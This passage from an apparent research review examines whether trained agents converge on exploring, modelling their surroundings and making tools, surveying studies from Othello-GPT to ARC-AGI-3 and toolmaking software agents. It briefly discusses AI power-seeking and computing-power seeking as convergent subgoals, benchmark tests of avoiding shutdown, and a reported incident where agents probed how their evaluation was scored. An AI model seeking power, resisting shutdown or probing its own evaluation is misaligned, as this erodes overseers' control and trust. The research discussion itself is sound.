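Some convergent subgoals require more understanding than others. Arbital notes that a system won't automatically see computing power as useful unless it understands that it is a program and that it achieves more when it runs on more hardware. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith's argument about power-seeking similarly requires that systems have what he calls strategic awareness, meaning that their models of the world represent fairly accurately what gaining power over people and their surroundings would lead to.

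Looking around requires much less understanding than seeking computing power or influence. A robot can learn to open a drawer before reaching for a spoon without representing itself as a robot. Making a simple tool requires some grasp of how objects affect one another, but not of the agent's own hardware. So an agent that learns from scratch should look around first, make simple tools later, and seek computing power or influence later still.

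This order could change for two reasons. First, reinforcement can strengthen requests for computing power even if the agent doesn't understand how computing power affects its results. Second, a language model is trained on a great deal of text about computers, software and AI systems before reinforcement learning begins, so it may be able to describe the benefits of more hardware before it learns to check a file that would help with its task. Researchers could test whether a lack of self-knowledge delays a subgoal by telling some agents how their hardware affects their results, telling others nothing, and comparing how often each group asks for more hardware.

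### Frequency and ease of learning as a rival explanation

Skills might appear in a regular order even if their usefulness for further goals had nothing to do with it. Michaud and colleagues propose that what a network learns comes in separate pieces, each a fact or a skill, and that training picks them up in order of how much they reduce prediction error. If every piece reduces the error equally whenever it applies, the order depends only on how often each one applies. They assume that the k-th most common piece applies with a probability proportional to

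1 / k^(α + 1)

If the time it takes to learn a piece is inversely proportional to its frequency, then with α = 0.4 the tenth piece takes about 25 times as many training steps as the first.

Michaud and colleagues tested the idea on 500 artificial tasks. Each task asked whether three particular digits in a string of zeros and ones contained an odd number of ones, and some tasks appeared more often than others. Networks mastered each task suddenly and learned the tasks roughly in order of frequency. In a series of language models of increasing size, however, predictions of most words in real text improved at several sizes instead of all at once. Michaud and colleagues suggest that most predictions draw on many pieces of knowledge.

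Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Physics of Skill Learning*, found a more complicated relation between frequency and time. They trained a small network on two independent tasks, one ten times as common as the other. Progress on the rare task became rapid only when the network had finished learning the common one, and the rare task took roughly twice as long to learn, not ten times. They explain this as competition for the network's parameters. In their simplified model, if u₁ and u₂ are the shares of two skills still to be learned, and p₁ and p₂ are the frequencies of the tasks, then

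u₂ = u₁^(p₂/p₁)

If the rare skill comes up a tenth as often as the common one, the network still has 63 per cent of the rare skill to learn when only 1 per cent of the common skill remains. The delay also depends on the rule that adjusts the network's parameters. In another simplified model, the delay grew roughly in proportion to the task's rarity under one rule and levelled off at about twice the time under another.

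Liu and colleagues saw the same sequential pattern when one task depended on another. So if a system learns to search files before writing programs, we can't tell from the order alone whether searching was more useful, more common in the training data, easier, or a prerequisite for programming.

Researchers would have to vary usefulness, frequency and ease one at a time to separate their effects. The table lists some experiments that could do this.

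| Experiment | Expected result if usefulness decides | Expected result if frequency and ease decide |
|---|---|---|
| Make two kinds of lookup equally common and equally easy, but let one help with many more tasks | The more helpful lookup appears first | Both appear at about the same time |
| Show many examples of a lookup that doesn't help with the agent's tasks | The agent soon drops it | The agent keeps doing it |
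| Give the agent longer series of similar jobs, with the same examples of toolmaking | Toolmaking appears earlier | Its timing hardly changes |
| Remove toolmaking from the training text but keep jobs that reward it | Toolmaking appears late, but does appear | Toolmaking may never appear |

The last experiment is the least decisive, because the rough score also predicts very slow progress when an agent hardly ever tries to make a tool.

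Reinforcement learning makes these comparisons harder, because an agent produces much of its own training data. If looking helps, the agent does it more often, so it also becomes more common in the data. Rentschler and Roberts's method avoids this problem by training agents on records of random choices, in which no action became more common because it had led to reward. Someone could repeat their slot-machine experiment with an extra lever that slightly reduces the agent's reward and reveals which machine is best. If agents learned to pull the lever when the machines stayed the same for 30 rounds, but not when they changed every round, how often the lever was pulled in the training data could not explain the difference.

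## Evidence that trained systems model and explore their surroundings

Researchers can check whether a trained system has a model of its surroundings by looking inside the system for information about them, or by giving it problems that require an accurate model. The two methods sometimes give different results. One network trained on human tournament games of the board game Othello did fairly well on the first test but failed the second almost completely. Both methods test whether a system has a model, so researchers need other experiments to find out whether it seeks information.

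### The board inside Othello-GPT

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8-by-8 board. A move is legal only if it traps at least one of the opponent's discs between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, on the move lists of 20 million random but legal games (*Emergent World Representations*, 2022). The training data contained only sequences of labels for squares, without the board or the rules. On new games, the model's top prediction for the next move was illegal 0.01 per cent of the time, compared with 93 per cent before training. Memorization can't explain this result, because the error rate was still only 0.02 per cent when Li and colleagues excluded all games with one particular opening move, out of four possible, from training.

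To find out whether the network kept track of the board, Li and colleagues used probes. A probe is a small program trained to predict a fact from a network's internal activity, the numbers its layers compute. If the probe succeeds on new games, the activity contains information about that fact. A flexible probe might compute the board itself from traces of the moves, so they ran the same probes on an untrained network. The lowest error rates were 1.7 per cent of squares for the trained network and about 25 per cent for the untrained one. Linear probes, which can only compute weighted sums, had error rates of at least 20 per cent.

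A probe can also find information that the network never uses. To check for this, Li and colleagues changed the network's internal activity until the probe read one square differently, for example as black instead of white, and compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. The predictions contained an average of 0.12 errors, counting both missing legal moves and included illegal ones, compared with 2.68 if the change had had no effect. The method worked equally well on positions that no legal game could reach, where the average fell from 2.59 errors to 0.06.

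In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) extended the work to seven language models. They found the board layout in all of them, with up to 99 per cent accuracy even when their method had no labelled boards to learn from.

Othello-GPT's representation of the current board is a world model under Zhu's definition, which covers any learned representation of an environment's structure, state or dynamics that helps with understanding, prediction or decisions. It does not meet Richens and colleagues' narrower definition, which requires predictions of what each action will lead to. The network learned from games that somebody else had generated, so it did not seek out the information itself.

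### Plans inside a model-free agent

Othello-GPT continues games without trying to win them, but *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) examines an agent trained to solve the puzzle game Sokoban. In the game, a player pushes four boxes onto four targets in a small walled grid, and one wrong push can make the puzzle impossible to finish. The agent learned by reinforcement over 250 million moves. It was model-free, meaning its designers gave it no separate component for predicting the effects of its moves.

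The agent's memory has the same layout as the grid, with a set of numbers for each square. Bush and colleagues trained linear probes to predict from these numbers which side the agent would next step onto the square from, if at all, and which direction it would next push a box off it. The probes did far better than similar ones that saw only the puzzle. Across the whole grid, the predictions usually formed connected paths from boxes to targets. In some puzzles, the memory first held a direct path that would not have worked, then a longer one that did. When the researchers made the agent stand still for five steps before its first move, the paths predicted its later actions more accurately.

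They then tried to change the agent's plan. They built puzzles with a short route, which the agent normally takes, and a long one. They edited the agent's memory, adding the pattern for "never" to squares on the short route and the pattern for a suitable direction at the start of the long one. The table shows how often the agent then solved the puzzle by the long route, and how often it did so when they added random patterns of similar strength instead.

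| Layer altered | Agent walks the long route | With random patterns | Agent pushes a box the long way | With random patterns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Random patterns also sometimes diverted the agent, but much less often. Bush and colleagues also tested versions of the agent saved during the first 50 million moves of training. The versions with clearer plans in memory gained more from extra time to compute, as expected if the agent was using those plans.

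The theorem about agents that can pursue many goals shows only that a competent policy contains predictive information. The Sokoban agent also uses its predictions to choose its actions. However, it could see the whole puzzle, the rules never changed, and its memory layout suited the puzzle's grid. Bush and colleagues found signs of planning in one other game and in a different type of network, but they leave open whether model-free agents generally learn to plan.

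*Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function* (2026) looks for a world model in a model-free agent that plays the survival game Crafter. The agent's value function estimates how much reward will follow from a given scene. The researchers changed only one detail of a scene and recorded how the estimate changed. The paper concludes that the value function forms a world model after long training. This is weaker evidence than the Sokoban experiments. An estimate of reward can rise when water appears nearby because water has often preceded reward, even if the agent does not predict the next scene.

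Probes can more easily extract information from networks trained specifically to predict. *What Do World Models Learn in RL?* (2026) examined two such networks on the Atari games Breakout and Pong. Linear probes could read the state of the game almost as well as flexible ones, and altering the networks' internal representations changed their predictions as expected.

### Good directions from an incoherent map

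A system can pass probe tests and still have a very confused model of its surroundings. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained language models on turn-by-turn directions between pickup and dropoff points of real taxi trips in Manhattan. One set of directions used the shortest routes, another used routes that varied as they might with traffic, and a third used random routes.

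Nearly every turn the models predicted was legal, and a probe could usually identify the current intersection from their internal activity. Vafa and colleagues then used a stricter test. Two drivers at the same intersection with the same destination can make the same turns, even if they arrived by different routes, so a model with a coherent map should allow the same continuations after both routes. In a separate test, they replaced some of a model's turns with random legal ones to simulate detours, and checked whether the model still reached the destination.

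| Training routes | Probe finds the intersection | Same continuations after both routes | Valid trips without detours | Valid trips with detours at 10% of turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 91% | 10% | 99% | 8% |
| Varied for traffic | 92% | 5% | 96% | 3% |
| Random | 99% | 50% | 99% | 100% |

Predicting legal turns is a weak test because many different positions allow the same moves. Vafa and colleagues illustrate this with a version of Connect Four that has seven columns, each 1,000 discs high. A program that picks columns at random, without any information about the board, makes a legal move in more than 99 per cent of positions. Vafa and colleagues also used the directions given by the model trained on random routes to reconstruct its map, which contained streets with impossible orientations and flyovers above other streets.

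Results on the stricter test depend on how probable a turn must be for the model to count as allowing it. Vafa and colleagues set the minimum at 1 per cent. When they lowered it to 0.01 per cent, the model trained on random routes gave the same continuations about four-fifths of the time instead of half, while still telling different places apart. So some of its apparent incoherence involved turns it would rarely have chosen. The models trained on efficient routes still failed in most cases, and their trouble with detours doesn't depend on this threshold.

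The models trained on random routes had more data, but this doesn't explain the whole difference. The model trained on varied routes did no better than the one trained on the shortest routes, despite having about ten times as many examples and a much larger network. Efficient trips use only some of the possible streets and turns, so they contain little information about what to do after a wrong turn. This is one reason for an agent to explore, since an agent that learns only from trips that went well may never find out about the roads it would need when a usual road closes.

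The results for Othello were similar. Vafa and colleagues tested two versions of Othello-GPT, one trained on the random games and one that Li and colleagues had trained on human tournament games. When two openings led to the same board, the first version allowed the same continuations 98 per cent of the time and the second almost never. Yet probes had misread only about 9 per cent of squares in the second version. When Vafa and colleagues substituted random legal moves 10 per cent of the time, the first version completed 97 per cent of games legally and the second 5 per cent. The effects of the variety and quantity of training data are hard to separate here, because the tournament records contained only about 140,000 games.

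Vafa and colleagues also gave seating puzzles to eight general-purpose language models, all now several generations old. GPT-4 solved every puzzle whose clues allowed only one seating arrangement. But when two different sets of clues left the same arrangements possible, it treated further clues the same way after both sets in only 21 per cent of the situations tested. The best model did so in 53 per cent.

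### From orbits to forces

Accurate prediction also doesn't guarantee knowledge that carries over to a new problem. In the seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler could predict where planets would be from the shapes of their orbits. Isaac Newton later explained those shapes by a force between the sun and each planet,

F ∝ m₁m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses and r is the distance between them. Newton's law also answers questions that Kepler's ellipses do not.

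Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a network on the orbits of 10 million simulated solar systems. Its predictions of the planets' positions explained more than 99.99 per cent of the variation. They then trained it a little further on examples of the forces to see how it would generalize. The formula that best described its predictions was different in each of five samples of solar systems, and none resembled Newton's law. Three of the five formulas left out distance. A network that had already learned something like Newton's law should have needed few examples to generalize correctly.

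The same study trained an Othello network further to predict whole boards. The predicted boards were often wrong but allowed the same legal moves as the real ones. This fits the result that an agent's memory only has to distinguish situations that require different actions. The network was originally trained to predict the next move, and distinguishing boards that allow the same moves would have done little to improve those predictions.

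*The Observer Effect in World Models* (Internò, Yamaguchi et al., 2026), one of two replies that appeared that year, argues that further training can destroy the knowledge that researchers are trying to measure. Its team instead used linear probes on unchanged networks, with simulations of fluids as well as orbits. In some tests, the physical quantities they recovered had a correlation above 0.90 with the true ones, while further training reduced the correlation to about 0.05. When they repeated the orbit experiment, the extra training made the network discard information about speed and distance and rely on the masses, which stay constant. They also found that more invasive tests made networks that had failed to learn a simulated supernova appear to have succeeded, because the learning happened during the tests.

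*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traces the failure to how the original network received its data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and given each interval an unrelated code, much as a language model treats words. The network had to learn from scratch which intervals were next to each other, and did so too imprecisely to work out distances well.

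Liu and colleagues gave a similar network ordinary numerical coordinates and added random noise during training to keep small errors from building up. The network learned to fit ellipses to the orbits, as Kepler did. When they also limited it to the planet's most recent positions, it developed internal representations of force, as in Newton's theory. With a long record, a network can predict the next position by continuing the curve, so representing what causes the motion helps it less.

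The two replies give different diagnoses. Internò and colleagues find that the network had information about forces and lost it, while Liu and colleagues find that it lacked a good map of space. Both could be partly right, since Liu and colleagues examined how the network encodes its inputs, and later layers may combine those encodings into something more accurate. An agent also has to apply what it knows to new tasks. Probing an unchanged network doesn't test this ability, and a test that retrains the network may underestimate it.

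### Language models that know and don't act

Sometimes a system has the relevant information and acts against it. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) studied language models moving through a simple grid. Probes could recover the state of the grid from the models' internal activity, but the models' moves were not always consistent with that state. In three cases the study describes, the model correctly reported that a wall blocked a direction and then chose that direction anyway.

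Letting the model reason in writing first made its moves more consistent with the state. The information that probes could recover also became less precise, so the improvement doesn't seem to come from a more precise internal representation of the grid. Altering the written reasoning, sometimes by a single suggested move, strongly changed which moves the model preferred. These results come from one small, predictable environment, but they are a reason not to assume that a model will act on information just because a probe can recover it.

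*World Agent* (2026) tests whether language models can keep a simulated world running. The model has to turn a continuing story into changes in the world's state and carry the consequences forward. In a second part, it sees only some of the world and has to predict what will happen and act towards a goal. Across eight models, scores fell steadily as the researchers removed structure they had built into the world. Every model was weakest at checking which events caused which. An agent needs this kind of causal knowledge when somebody changes its environment, so these models may cope less well with a changed world than with a familiar one.

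### Slot machines in a prompt

To study information seeking, researchers have to let a system choose what to observe. *Can large language models explore in-context?* (2024) had GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 choose repeatedly among slot machines with unknown chances of paying out. The prompt described the problem and listed the results so far, and the models received no further training. In more than 60 per cent of runs with the simplest prompt, GPT-4 stopped choosing the best machine in the later rounds.

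An agent can fail in this way just by always choosing whatever has worked best so far. Suppose one machine pays out 60 per cent of the time and another 40 per cent, and the agent tries each once. With probability 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16, the better machine fails and the worse one pays. The better machine then has an average of zero, while the worse one's average will stay above zero, so the agent will never try the better machine again, however many rounds are left. To find out that the machine is better, it would need to try it again despite the bad first result.

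Those models are now old, and later work has found that a model's exploration also depends on wording. *Semantic Bandits* (Austin, Suleman and Cheung, 2026) reports that language models explored less when the slot machines had informative labels in ordinary language. Exploring less helped the models when the labels matched the rewards, but severely hurt their performance when they did not.

An agent that trusts the labels can reasonably explore less. In the earlier box example, an agent that was already 90 per cent sure of box A had no use for a test that was right 80 per cent of the time. But a good learner would also stop trusting the labels once the results contradicted them. An experimenter testing whether a model seeks information therefore has to consider what the model already expects. A model that expects a machine called "jackpot" to pay well may choose it at once, even if it would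 explore a set of machines with meaningless names.

Rentschler and Roberts showed that reinforcement learning can teach a small language model to explore slot machines by practising on them. Developers also use reinforcement learning to improve models at work such as programming. That training could make a model explore more, by teaching it to investigate before it acts, or less, by teaching it to settle quickly on whatever has earned reward before. To find out which, researchers would have to test the same model on the same slot machines before and after the training, using uninformative labels for the machines.

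### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the ARC Prize Foundation, consists of small turn-based games with no instructions and no stated objective, whereas an agent in a slot-machine problem knows that it should collect payouts. According to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), an agent has to explore, build a model that predicts what its actions will do, work out which outcomes are worth aiming for, and plan how to reach them. In earlier versions of the benchmark, systems were given examples and had to infer the rule behind them, so they never had to decide what to look at next.

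*Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (2025) describes the six preview games released before the full benchmark. Each had 8 to 10 levels, and each new level introduced new mechanics, so players had to keep learning. The organizers ranked agents by levels completed and broke ties in favor of the agent that took fewer actions. An agent could take up to 96,000 steps in a game, but experimenting carefully gave it an advantage over one that completed as many levels while acting at random more often. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) explains that the full benchmark's scoring would let researchers compare how efficiently people and AI systems learn, measured in actions.

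People can solve every game in the benchmark. When it was released in March 2026, the best score by a leading AI model was 0.50 per cent, according to the foundation's revised figures from April. The foundation later reported scores of 30.16 per cent for Claude Opus 5 (*Claude Opus 5*, July 2026) and 62.7 per cent for GPT-6 Astra using the foundation's Standard harness (*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, September 2026). A harness is the software that passes observations to a model and carries out its actions. The foundation uses the Standard harness to compare models on equal terms.

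On the same day, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9 per cent with another harness, which uses features that OpenAI designed for managing the model's working record of the game. The model was the same, so the software around it caused the difference. As in Rentschler and Roberts's experiments, exploring helps an agent only if it can remember what it has tried.

The rise from 0.50 to 62.7 per cent in six months is strong evidence that AI systems have become better at learning unfamiliar environments by acting in them. It doesn't show which of the four abilities improved most. A model might explore more cleverly, or it might guess the rules sooner because it has read about many similar games. Because the scoring rewards using few actions, a model that needs less exploration can score higher than one that explores more.

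### When nothing demands exploration

ARC-AGI-3 measures the ability to explore, because its games require exploration. Even a system that never investigates voluntarily would have to press buttons to find out what they do, so a high score doesn't show that it would investigate in other settings. To observe a tendency to explore, researchers need a task that an agent can complete without exploring but that gives it a chance to learn something helpful.

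Evidence from deployed or experimental systems outside such tests is harder to interpret. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026), METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, concluded that the agents involved in a security incident that July seemed mainly to want to understand how their evaluation was scored. The convergence thesis would lead us to expect this, since knowing how a task is scored helps with almost any scored task. But a single incident can't establish how often agents seek information. And because scoring was closely connected to the agents' results, the finding doesn't show that they would study parts of their environment less obviously relevant to success.

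Tests of instrumental convergence in language models, such as the benchmark InstrumentalEval (2025), can show whether models explore their surroundings only if they score information seeking separately. If a test combines several subgoals in one overall rate, a high rate may come entirely from other subgoals, such as avoiding being switched off, which is no evidence about whether a model would look up a fact. Even a separate score would be hard to interpret if the instructions told the model to pursue its goal regardless of the consequences, since the model might investigate only because of those instructions.

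A small change to a game like those in ARC-AGI-3 would give a better test. Suppose the agent already knows a slow but reliable way to finish every level, and nobody mentions an unfamiliar switch in the corner. Trying the switch takes 6 actions, and there is an even chance that it saves 4 actions on each remaining level. With n levels left, the expected saving from trying it is

0.5 × 4n − 6 = 2n − 6

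An agent with two levels left should ignore the switch, since trying it would lose 2 actions on average. With eight levels left, it should try the switch, for an average gain of 10 actions. An agent that tries the switch only when eight levels are left is responding to how useful the information would be. If it tries the switch in both cases, it may have a habit of pressing things. If it never tries the switch, it may not have noticed that the switch could help, which the experimenter could check by asking it after the game what the switch might have been for.

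## Evidence that trained systems use and create tools

Researchers have trained agents that learned to use objects as tools without being explicitly rewarded for it. They have also built many language-model agents that write programs for their own later use. In most of these systems, the instructions or the surrounding software tell the agent to write the programs, so the results show that the agents can make tools but not that they would do so unprompted.

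### Six strategies in a game of hide-and-seek

In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (2019), Baker and colleagues at OpenAI trained teams of agents to play hide-and-seek in a simulated world with walls, boxes and ramps. Each game had one to three hiders and one to three seekers. Agents could walk, drag objects, and lock objects in place so that only their own team could unlock them. The seekers had to stay still for the first 40 per cent of the game, which gave the hiders time to prepare. After that, the hiders earned 1 point at each step if they were all hidden and lost 1 point if a seeker could see any of them. The seekers' reward was the reverse. Agents also lost points for leaving the play area, but they never earned any for touching an object.

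| Phase | New strategy | Games played by then |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Hiders run away and seekers chase them | Early in training |
| 2 | Hiders push boxes together into a shelter and lock them | About 25 million |
| 3 | Seekers use ramps to climb into the shelter | About 100 million |
| 4 | Hiders move the ramps out of reach and lock them before the seekers can move | About 110 million |
| 5 | Seekers ride on top of a box to the shelter | About 380 million |
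| 6 | Hiders lock all the boxes before building the shelter | More than 380 million |

In the fifth phase, a seeker dragged a box to a ramp that the hiders had locked at the edge of the play area. It climbed the ramp, stepped onto the box and rode it to the shelter. This worked because the simulation let agents move a box they were holding even while they stood on it. Baker and colleagues had expected the fourth phase to be the last.

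The two teams had opposite rewards, yet both learned to use the boxes and ramps. This is an example of instrumental convergence on tool use, though a limited one, because both teams played the same game with the same few objects.

The order of the phases is harder to interpret. Both teams could run and chase before either made much use of objects, and the first shelters took about 25 million games. This fits the earlier prediction that an agent learning from scratch will be slow to discover tools. But each strategy was a response to the one before it. Seekers gain little from climbing a ramp until the hiders have a shelter, so ramp use was likely to come after shelters even if ramps were easy to use. The experiment also can't show whether information seeking comes before tool use, because the seekers were rewarded for having a hider in view. Searching was therefore part of their task rather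 than a subgoal they had to discover in training.

The designers also supplied every object. Agents use a tool when they push a ramp against a wall, and they build something when they arrange boxes into a shelter, but they don't have to shape a new part for either, as a child does when bending a wire into a hook. Riding the box comes closest to invention because the seekers used familiar objects in a way the designers had not foreseen.

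Baker and colleagues then tested whether the agents' skills carried over to five new tasks. They compared agents that had played hide-and-seek with agents that started from nothing and with agents that had first received an intrinsic reward for reaching unfamiliar states. The hide-and-seek players had an advantage in three tasks:

- finding a box in a set of rooms, locking it and returning to the start;
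- locking several boxes in an order that the agent had to discover by trying;
- moving boxes to marked positions.

The agents did slightly worse at counting objects that had passed out of sight, and they learned a little more slowly to build a shelter around a cylinder, which is surprising because they had built shelters in millions of games. Baker and colleagues suspect that the agents' skills were entangled, so that it was hard to reuse one without the others. An agent can therefore become very good at building one thing without learning to build in general.

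In another comparison, Baker and colleagues trained agents without the hide-and-seek game, rewarding them only for reaching unfamiliar states. A lone agent moved boxes a lot when the reward considered only the boxes' positions, but agents moved them much less when it considered everything they could observe. To get agents to handle objects this way, the designers had to single out box positions in the reward, whereas competition in hide-and-seek gave agents a reason to move boxes without that guidance.

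### Voyager and other early toolmakers

A language model can make a tool by writing a program and saving it. *Voyager* (2023) describes an agent that does this while playing the building game Minecraft. *VoyagerVision* (2025) describes Voyager as three cooperating agents. One chooses the next task based on the character's surroundings and belongings. A second writes a program to carry it out, and a third checks whether the program worked and suggests corrections if it didn't. Successful programs go into a skill library, where later programs can call them.

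Voyager could use its library of stored programs to solve unfamiliar tasks in a new Minecraft world, where other systems struggled, so the programs were useful beyond the tasks that had produced them. But the language model never had to judge whether a program was worth keeping, because the surrounding software stored every successful one. The software also chose tasks to maximize exploration. Voyager explored and made tools because it was designed to, much as an agent explores when it is given an intrinsic reward for doing so.

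In *Large Language Models as Tool Makers* (2023), a powerful, expensive model wrote a Python function for a type of task, and a cheaper model then used the function on similar tasks. The pair performed about as well as more expensive models at a lower cost. This fits the break-even condition, but the researchers, rather than the models, recognized that reuse would save money and arranged the work accordingly.

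Other systems from this period also had toolmaking built in. According to the survey *Large Language Model Agent* (2025), CREATOR ran its model through four fixed stages (creation, decision, execution and reflection), and CRAFT turned GPT-4's solutions into a collection of reusable code. Later designs continued this approach. *Evolving from Tool User to Creator via Training-Free Experience Reuse* (2026) adds a separate module that turns one-off tools into reusable ones, and the prompt in *Mem²Evolve* (2026) tells the model to create a tool and specifies the tool's name, purpose and core logic.

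### Software agents that write their own tools

In *Live-SWE-agent*, Xia, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave language models real software problems and let them write tools while they worked. The agent started with only a shell, a program that runs typed commands. One model wrote an editing tool that, unlike the usual shell command, gave a warning when the text to be replaced was missing. For a library catalogue, the agent wrote a program that displayed the catalogue's unusual record format in readable form.

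The agent was instructed to create these tools and told that it should at least make a simple editing tool. After each step, it was prompted to consider whether any new tool would help, and told that being able to use basic commands was no reason not to make one.

The table compares these agents with a simpler version that had no such instructions, on the 500 problems of the benchmark SWE-bench Verified.

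| Model | Solved without toolmaking | Solved with toolmaking | Cost per problem without | Cost per problem with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Mini | 59.8% | 63.0% | $0.04 | $0.05 |
| GPT-5 | 65.0% | 68.4% | $0.28 | $0.27 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 70.6% | 75.4% | $0.56 | $0.68 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 74.2% | 77.4% | $0.46 | $0.48 |

All four models solved 3 to 5 percentage points more of the problems, usually at a slightly higher cost. But on a smaller set of 50 problems, the success rate of the weaker GPT-5-Nano fell from 44 to 14 per cent. It did not understand what the tools were for and often got stuck in a loop. Pushing an agent to make tools can therefore greatly reduce its performance if it lacks the ability.

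It is less clear that the tools themselves produced the gains. On the same 50 problems, Claude 4.5 Sonnet solved 62 per cent without toolmaking. With the initial instructions but no reminders, it made an average of 2.92 tools per problem and solved 64 per cent, or one more problem. With the reminders, it made 3.28 tools per problem and solved 76 per cent. Most of the improvement came with the reminders, although they added only about a third of a tool per problem. Xia and colleagues think the reminders led to tools better suited to each problem. Pausing to reflect may also have helped in itself, but they didn't test reminders that asked the model to reflect without mentioning tools. With only 50 problems, some of the difference could be due to chance.

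The agent discarded its tools after each problem, so each tool had to be worth making for that problem alone. Xia and colleagues leave reusing tools across problems to future work. They also compare their agent with systems that rewrite their own software before the work begins. Such rewriting may count as self-improvement rather than tool creation, depending on where the boundary of the agent lies. On 60 problems, their agent solved 65.0 per cent, compared with 53.3 per cent for one such system, the Darwin-Gödel Machine, a single run of which cost around $22,000.

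Alita, another 2025 system, makes tools for a general assistant. According to *MCP-Zero* (2025), it searches the web for code, copies existing projects, sets up whatever they need and runs them. Much of this is adapting tools rather than inventing them. Alita is designed to build whatever tool is missing, so its toolmaking isn't spontaneous. *Phronix* (2026) reports that Alita answered 75.15 per cent of the questions in GAIA, a test for general assistants, at the first attempt. *Autogenesis* (2026) notes that a higher figure, 87.27 per cent, allows three attempts per question. It also warns that the systems tested on GAIA use different models, tools and budgets. We therefore can't tell from a high score how much Alita's own tools contributed.

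Developers can also train toolmaking directly. *Joint Optimization of Tool Creation and Use for Large Language Model Agents* (2026) used reinforcement learning to teach one small model both to write tools and to use them, so that the model learned from how well its own tools worked. Its tools were as good as those of a model about ten times larger, and they also helped a model less than a tenth of its size that was not involved in the training. Reinforcement can therefore strengthen toolmaking greatly, but here the training procedure required the model to make tools.

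### A toolbox that saved little

*Is Bash All You Need?* tested agents on a long series of office tasks. Some agents could save programs in a folder that remained available throughout, and their prompts encouraged but did not require them to make reusable tools. Other agents did the same tasks with a shell but without the folder or the encouragement. The tasks came from TheAgentCompany, which simulates work at a software firm, and APEX-Agents, which covers banking, consulting and law.

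| Tasks and model | Score, shell only | Score, shell and toolbox | Cost per task, shell only | Cost per task, shell and toolbox | Tools made | Tools used in later tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TheAgentCompany, Opus-4.8 | 69.4% | 67.1% | $0.37 | $0.35 | 21 | 12 |
| TheAgentCompany, GPT-5.5 | 67.1% | 66.4% | $0.56 | $0.61 | 12 | 6 |
| APEX-Agents, Opus-4.8 | 48.5% | 46.9% | $0.48 | $0.50 | 32 | 14 |
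| APEX-Agents, GPT-5.5 | 44.6% | 45.9% | $0.40 | $0.44 | 10 | 10 |

The differences in score are small enough to be chance, and the toolbox lowered the cost in only one of the four cases. In 254 APEX-Agents runs, the agents used one program to extract text from documents, and in 122 TheAgentCompany runs they used another to fetch files from the firm's server, so lack of use doesn't explain these results.

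A likelier explanation is that these models can write the program they need when they need it. Calling a stored tool made their commands shorter, but for Opus-4.8 it worked about as often as writing new code (94.0 per cent against 95.3 per cent on TheAgentCompany), and for GPT-5.5 it worked somewhat less often than writing new code. If an agent can rewrite a program in one step, a stored copy saves almost no effort per use, and the total saved over even hundreds of uses may be less than the effort of making, storing and finding the tool. A capable agent may therefore have less reason than a weak one to keep a collection of small tools, and more reason to work on tools that would be hard to make again.

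### Invention as the assigned task

Some AI systems have found methods that nobody knew before. The best known is AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes how AlphaEvolve keeps a population of programs, each a possible solution to a problem. A language model changes some of the better programs, an evaluator runs and scores the results, and the best survive to the next round. The survey *Towards Scientific Intelligence* (2025) lists improvements that AlphaEvolve has found in data-centre scheduling, circuit design and software for multiplying matrices, as well as new mathematical constructions.

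These are inventions, and several open systems now work similarly. *CodeEvolve* (2025) reports that its system matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine problems. It also beat two other open systems, OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve, on six of nine problems with the same budget.

But people assign these systems the task of inventing, so their success isn't evidence that invention emerges as a subgoal. In *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), which applies AlphaEvolve to computing on encrypted data, a person has to provide expert instructions, a first program to improve, and the evaluator that determines which programs are better. Specialists in *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) spent many months finding the constraints and scoring rules that led AlphaEvolve to valid solutions.

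An agent that invented something to serve another goal would itself have to notice that a slow procedure was holding it back, decide what would count as a better one, and judge when further searching was no longer worthwhile. In AlphaEvolve, users make these decisions. The system does show that current methods can sometimes find the invention once these decisions have been made.

### Tools that agents may have made unprompted

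The closest evidence for spontaneous toolmaking comes from *CUAWright* (Lu, Lee and colleagues, 2026), which gave language models a shell, a working folder, and a range of tasks in ordinary desktop software. GPT-5.6 Sol saved at least one program in 89 of 105 tasks. It saved 776 programs in all and ran 192 of them (24.7 per cent) more than once within the same task.

In one task, the agent had to find medical records from 2024 among the files on a desktop. It wrote a program that combined all the image files into one large image and then read off everything it needed at once. With this tool, the agent didn't have to inspect the images one by one, so the tool could save effort even if the agent used it only once.

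Lu, Lee and colleagues call this behaviour emergent. How spontaneous it was depends on what the agent's standing instructions said about making programs, since the folder was there partly so that agents could build tools in it. The shell was also the agent's only means of acting, so saving a program was an ordinary step in its work. The count includes any saved code, most of which the agent ran no more than once, so many of these files may have been temporary scripts rather than lasting tools.

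When the agent was told not to change files through the shell, its average score fell from 67.9 to 55.5 per cent and its cost per task rose from $4.4 to $4.9. The rule stopped it from saving tools, keeping notes and editing documents directly, so we can't tell how much of the drop came from losing the tools.

They also cite mixed results on whether agents readily use programs. The paper introducing OSWorld 2.0, the benchmark they used, found that recent models increasingly choose to write code even in an environment built for mouse and keyboard. Fan and colleagues found that giving an agent ready-made programs doesn't ensure that it will use them effectively.

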